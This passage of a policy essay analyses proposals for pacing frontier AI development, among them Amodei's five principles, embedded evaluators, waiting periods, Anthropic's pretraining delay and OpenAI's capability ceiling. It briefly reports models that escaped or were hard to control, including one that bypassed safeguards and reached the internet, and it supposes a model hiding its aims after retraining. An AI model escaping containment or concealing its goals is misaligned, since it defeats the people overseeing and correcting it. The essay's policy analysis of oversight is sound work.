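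5. *Pacing the frontier.* Once a model passes a set level of ability, its developer may not go on training it or deploy it unless safety and security have improved to match, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports.

| | June | September | 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| When do outsiders look? | Around release | Continuously, including at how a model is trained | From the start of training |
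| What could someone block? | Deployment | Nothing specific; companies and governments would agree on limits | Deployment and training |
| Who could block it? | The government, after an outside assessment | Not stated | The government or testers it licenses |
| Is there a limit on AI building AI? | No, though testers would assess the risk | Limits on the rate of progress, not yet defined | A compulsory wait |

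The fifth principle closely resembles Anthropic's promise to stop training, which the company withdrew in February. Amodei is now asking Congress to impose a very similar requirement on every frontier company, which is consistent with Anthropic's argument against pausing on its own.

The principle would also go further than the laws in California, New York and the EU. How much further depends on details that a set of principles can leave open. Legislators would have to decide who sets the thresholds, how to tell during training that a model has reached one, and whether training stops while the company disputes the finding.

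### What an embedded evaluator may see, report and stop

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to an AI company. Most outside testers get a nearly finished model for a limited time. An embedded team could read internal discussions, watch a training run live, and notice that staff had switched off an alarm. Amodei describes a team that checks whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, reports incidents, and helps assess the alignment of both training processes and completed models. He names METR as a possible evaluator and calls embedded evaluation the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

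That claim seems right. If five companies agree to wait 60 days before using a new model in research, each needs to know that the other four are waiting. They won't learn this from a published framework, but they might from someone based inside each company.

But the description does not give the evaluators power to stop anything. They can find and report that a company is breaking its own commitments, and their influence then depends on who reads the report. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Those supervisors have influence because their agency can order a bank to change what it does, and METR has no such agency behind it. Anthropic's current arrangement would be much closer to the banking model if it were backed by the second principle, with the evaluators' findings going to a body that could block training.

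Companies can also limit what evaluators publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's October study. Evaluators who depend on a company for access may become reluctant to embarrass it, as bank supervisors sometimes have with banks. A law could help by letting someone other than the company choose the evaluators and renew their contract.

### What a waiting period would do

Anthropic has adopted a trial version of the fourth principle. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research to make future models more capable, though safety and security staff may use it. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh, who cites Reuters.

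A 14-day wait delays each new generation of models by less than 14 days, because researchers keep working with the previous model in the meantime. Suppose the current model lets a company build the next one in 120 days, and each new model, once researchers can use it, halves the time needed for the one after. These numbers are invented and the halving is fast, but they illustrate how the rule works.

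| Wait before a new model may help | Days until the fifth new model | Days between the fourth and the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 232.5 | 7.5 |
| 14 days | 260.5 | 14.5 |
| 60 days | 330 | 30 |
| 90 days | 360 | 30 |

With no wait, the fifth model arrives about a week after the fourth, which leaves almost no time to test anything. A 14-day wait postpones the fifth model by only four weeks. Its main effect is at the end, where it nearly doubles the gap between models. A 60-day wait postpones the fifth model by more than three months and leaves a month between the last two. A 90-day wait postpones the fifth model by another month but doesn't lengthen the final gap.

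The rule is weak while progress is slow and gets stronger as progress speeds up, as a speed limit should. The waits delay each model but don't stop the acceleration, so the gaps between models keep shrinking. The rule also depends on someone deciding whether a model "advances the frontier". A company could release many small improvements, each too minor to qualify, or argue that a piece of research was really about safety. Embedded evaluators would help judge such cases.

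Waiting puts Anthropic at a disadvantage because its rivals don't have to wait. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the leap in its Gemini model.

### A delay before pretraining, and doubts among the staff

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Constantin reports that more than 100 technical staff,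 including senior leaders of capabilities work, are moving to alignment, security and safeguards.

Anthropic's delay is a temporary refusal at the earliest of the five points where a company can refuse. Anthropic had no new model to test, but it decided from what it knew about its current models and its own security that it was not ready to start, despite OpenAI's argument that evidence arrives only once a model exists. The delay therefore shows that a review before pretraining can end in something other than approval. Anthropic still sets the standard for its own review and will judge in January whether it has met it.

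Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, rose 15.9 per cent that day, ABC News reported. The rise is weak evidence against the belief that markets will punish any company that slows down, since it covers only one day's trading and the other announcements may have mattered more.

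Some employees had gone further than their chief executive. On 24 November Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

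This report is valuable for studying non-decisions because it shows a demand to stop training coming from inside the companies, but it doesn't establish how many people wanted a stop, whether they raised it with anyone in authority, or what answer they got. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Anthropic's delay became public six days later, but the report can't have caused it because the company had already planned it. Most existing rules, in company frameworks and in law, apply fully only when a model is released. If companies kept the models internal, outsiders could therefore do least about the ones that worried employees most.

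### OpenAI's limit on how capable AI may become

OpenAI answered Amodei within hours. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit.

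Amodei's speed limit would control how quickly models improve, while OpenAI proposes a ceiling on how far ahead of people they may get at any given time. Altman and Brockman argue, unusually for an AI company, that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, so good alignment would not be enough to justify building it. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

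Taken at face value, "never" is a possible answer here, which puts OpenAI closer than expected to the signatories of the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. But OpenAI wants development to continue up to each limit, and nobody has yet said where the first limit lies or who would enforce it. OpenAI's own record on holding back is mixed, but it has done so at least once. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet.

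### Pacing without stopping

Amodei distinguishes slowing AI development from stopping it. In September he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

Amodei's own proposals are hard to distinguish from the pause he rejects. A regulator that blocks a model's training until its safeguards catch up has halted that training, and the halt is indefinite if they never do. Anthropic's six-week delay is a pause in pretraining. In June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism. Amodei must be rejecting something narrower than his wording suggests, presumably a halt that applies to everyone, whatever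 their safeguards.

Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a halt. The first is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI before democracies do. This is a good argument against a halt by democracies alone, but not against one that China also joined and that both sides could verify. Amodei's own third step is an attempt to coordinate with China. He could reply that full verification is a long way off. That is probably true, but it is a reason to call such a halt infeasible, not undesirable.

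His second reason is the benefits of AI, but they are a stronger reason to build it eventually than to build it this year. He feels the harm of delay personally, since his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. But he already accepts that kind of harm when he asks for a slower pace, and he thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

The argument then depends on the third reason, that AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. As Mowshowitz reads him, Amodei has to believe that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, because Anthropic's strategy would make no sense otherwise. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but doubts that they will do the same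 for much more capable ones.

Amodei would reply that the risk is not fixed. People used to ask him whether AI's benefits were worth its risks, and he thinks this framing was wrong because developers can change the odds by how they build it. They therefore have to ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it. He is right that the two questions are connected. But even the best available approach might leave a risk too high to accept, in which case the question of whether to build AI would remain.

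Under the classification used for the other documents, Amodei treats the general question of whether AI development should continue as answered with reasons, not open. His promise to stop specifies the belief that would trigger it, but not what evidence should produce that belief or who would have to act. He could add both quite easily. For example, Anthropic could say that if embedded evaluators found a model hiding its aims after two attempts to retrain it, the board would have to vote on whether to continue. The narrower question of whether Anthropic should train its next model now is open, and more visibly so than it was in the summer.

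### Who should set the pace

Even when executives call for restraint, they still make the decisions about it. The signatories of the 2023 letter objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", and those leaders decided on the pauses, the 14 days and the January review. Amodei largely accepts this objection. He wrote in June that neither governments nor companies could safely be entrusted with AI on their own, and in September that society must have a say. His five principles would give public bodies part of the decision.

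They would not move all of it, because he has also proposed what the public bodies should decide. Legislators who start from his list will argue about how long a waiting period should be, and may not ask whether the public wants AI that can build its successors at all. They are free to ask, and Sanders and Casar already have. It is hard to blame an executive for offering a draft that others can reject, especially when Congress had so few drafts.

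Some people suspect Anthropic of serving its own interests. Nolan noted in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares and seemed to be competing to look more concerned about safety, without slowing down so much that they lost customers. A slowdown could also benefit whichever developer is ahead when it starts. Amodei himself argued in September that developers would not lose their commercial advantage under coordinated pacing.

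That last motive doesn't explain the proposals very well. A waiting period delays the company with the best new model more than the company behind it, and a capability threshold stops the leader first, while the others catch up. Rules that apply only near the frontier also spare the small competitors that an incumbent would want regulation to shut out. Mowshowitz, who doesn't admire the strategy, strongly agrees with Amodei that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements that states can add to, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Both positions could cost Anthropic money.

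Mowshowitz objects more sharply to Amodei's case for leading the race. Amodei thinks that when a leading company behaves well, the others improve too, because they copy the practices that attract good recruits. He concedes that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is then encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, which is a bad trade-off if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Amodei admits that a company can also set an example from second place, but he thinks this works less well.

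Critics had firmer evidence in leaked text that Anthropic had drafted for a federal bill. The text would have overridden state laws too broadly. Amodei replied at length on X, and 凤凰网 published a Chinese translation on 7 December in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He accepted that the provision overriding state laws was too broad and that his staff should not have made the text look like a complete bill. He hadn't read it. He explained that it was meant to turn an earlier proposal on testing and release into legal language, while the work on pacing was still under way. This is plausible given the dates, since the June essay was about release. It also means that for some months the only Anthropic text circulating on Capitol Hill was one that its chief executive now partly disowns.

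Amodei gave an example of a position that looks self-serving but, he thinks, isn't. Some people want a regulator with a general power to block any model, while he prefers one that must follow a set procedure, such as going to court. He argues that an agency may become lax if it never has to justify itself, and that having to persuade a judge forces it to be rigorous. That may be so, but procedure also takes time. If a company can keep training while the case is heard, a court requirement could make the power nearly useless against a three-month training run. If training stops until the court rules, the delay does the public very little harm. Amodei's argument is sound only under the second rule, so a bill would have to specify which rule applies.

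### What opened the question

Kingdon's account of agendas fits much of this. In the problem stream, Anthropic disclosed in April that its unreleased Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and the summer's escapes followed. METR then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. In the policy stream, the employees admitted in July that nobody had the tools for pacing, and by the end of November leading companies had made two proposals. Work from outside the companies included AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability are developed in a given jurisdiction, and suggests starting at home before seeking an international agreement.

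The most recent changes in the debate were political. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports the view that voters used the midterms to express unhappiness about AI. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill.

The common theme of all the documents, from June onwards, is the companies' discovery that AI was speeding up their own research. The order of events shows that the election cannot have caused the July letter or the September essay, though it may have encouraged Amodei to write down legislative principles when he did. The Hugging Face attack cannot have started the discussion either, because Anthropic had called for a pause mechanism seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack. The attack probably helped everyone understand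 a danger that insiders had already forecast and found alarming.

Commercial motives may have affected the timing and tone, but they poorly explain why a company would ask the government to take the power to block that company's training runs. The effect of employee pressure is harder to judge, because the most influential signatories were also executives and the companies endorsed the letter within hours of its publication.

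None of this explains why the question began as one about speed. Amodei's reason for not asking it earlier is that he thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them for that purpose to doing psychology on bacteria. That is a fair argument against a pause for research, but the 2023 letter also asked for time to write rules, and writing rules did not require models that were already dangerous.

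Another explanation is the AI companies' power, and Amodei gave some evidence for it in his December reply. By his account, California's SB 1047 had almost no chance in 2024 unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral, and all of them loathed it. He wrote that SB 53's author later had to compromise until one large company besides Anthropic would stay neutral. Amodei was defending his own record of supporting modest bills, so he had reason to stress how little was possible. But if he is right, legislators wrote what a few companies would tolerate, much as Gary's officials did with U.S. Steel when they wrote their smoke ordinance. People who learn this propose a speed limit because they expect anything stronger to fail.

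How the new Congress handles AI legislation will help distinguish between these explanations. Until this autumn, it could be argued that nobody had offered legislators a workable way to refuse a training run. A company that would be among the first affected has now outlined one, and Amodei expects the next few months to be an intense period for AI legislation. If the powers over training make it into a bill while the companies lobby on it, they were probably left out before because nobody had proposed a way to use them. If a committee drops them but keeps the testing rules, there should be a record of who removed them.
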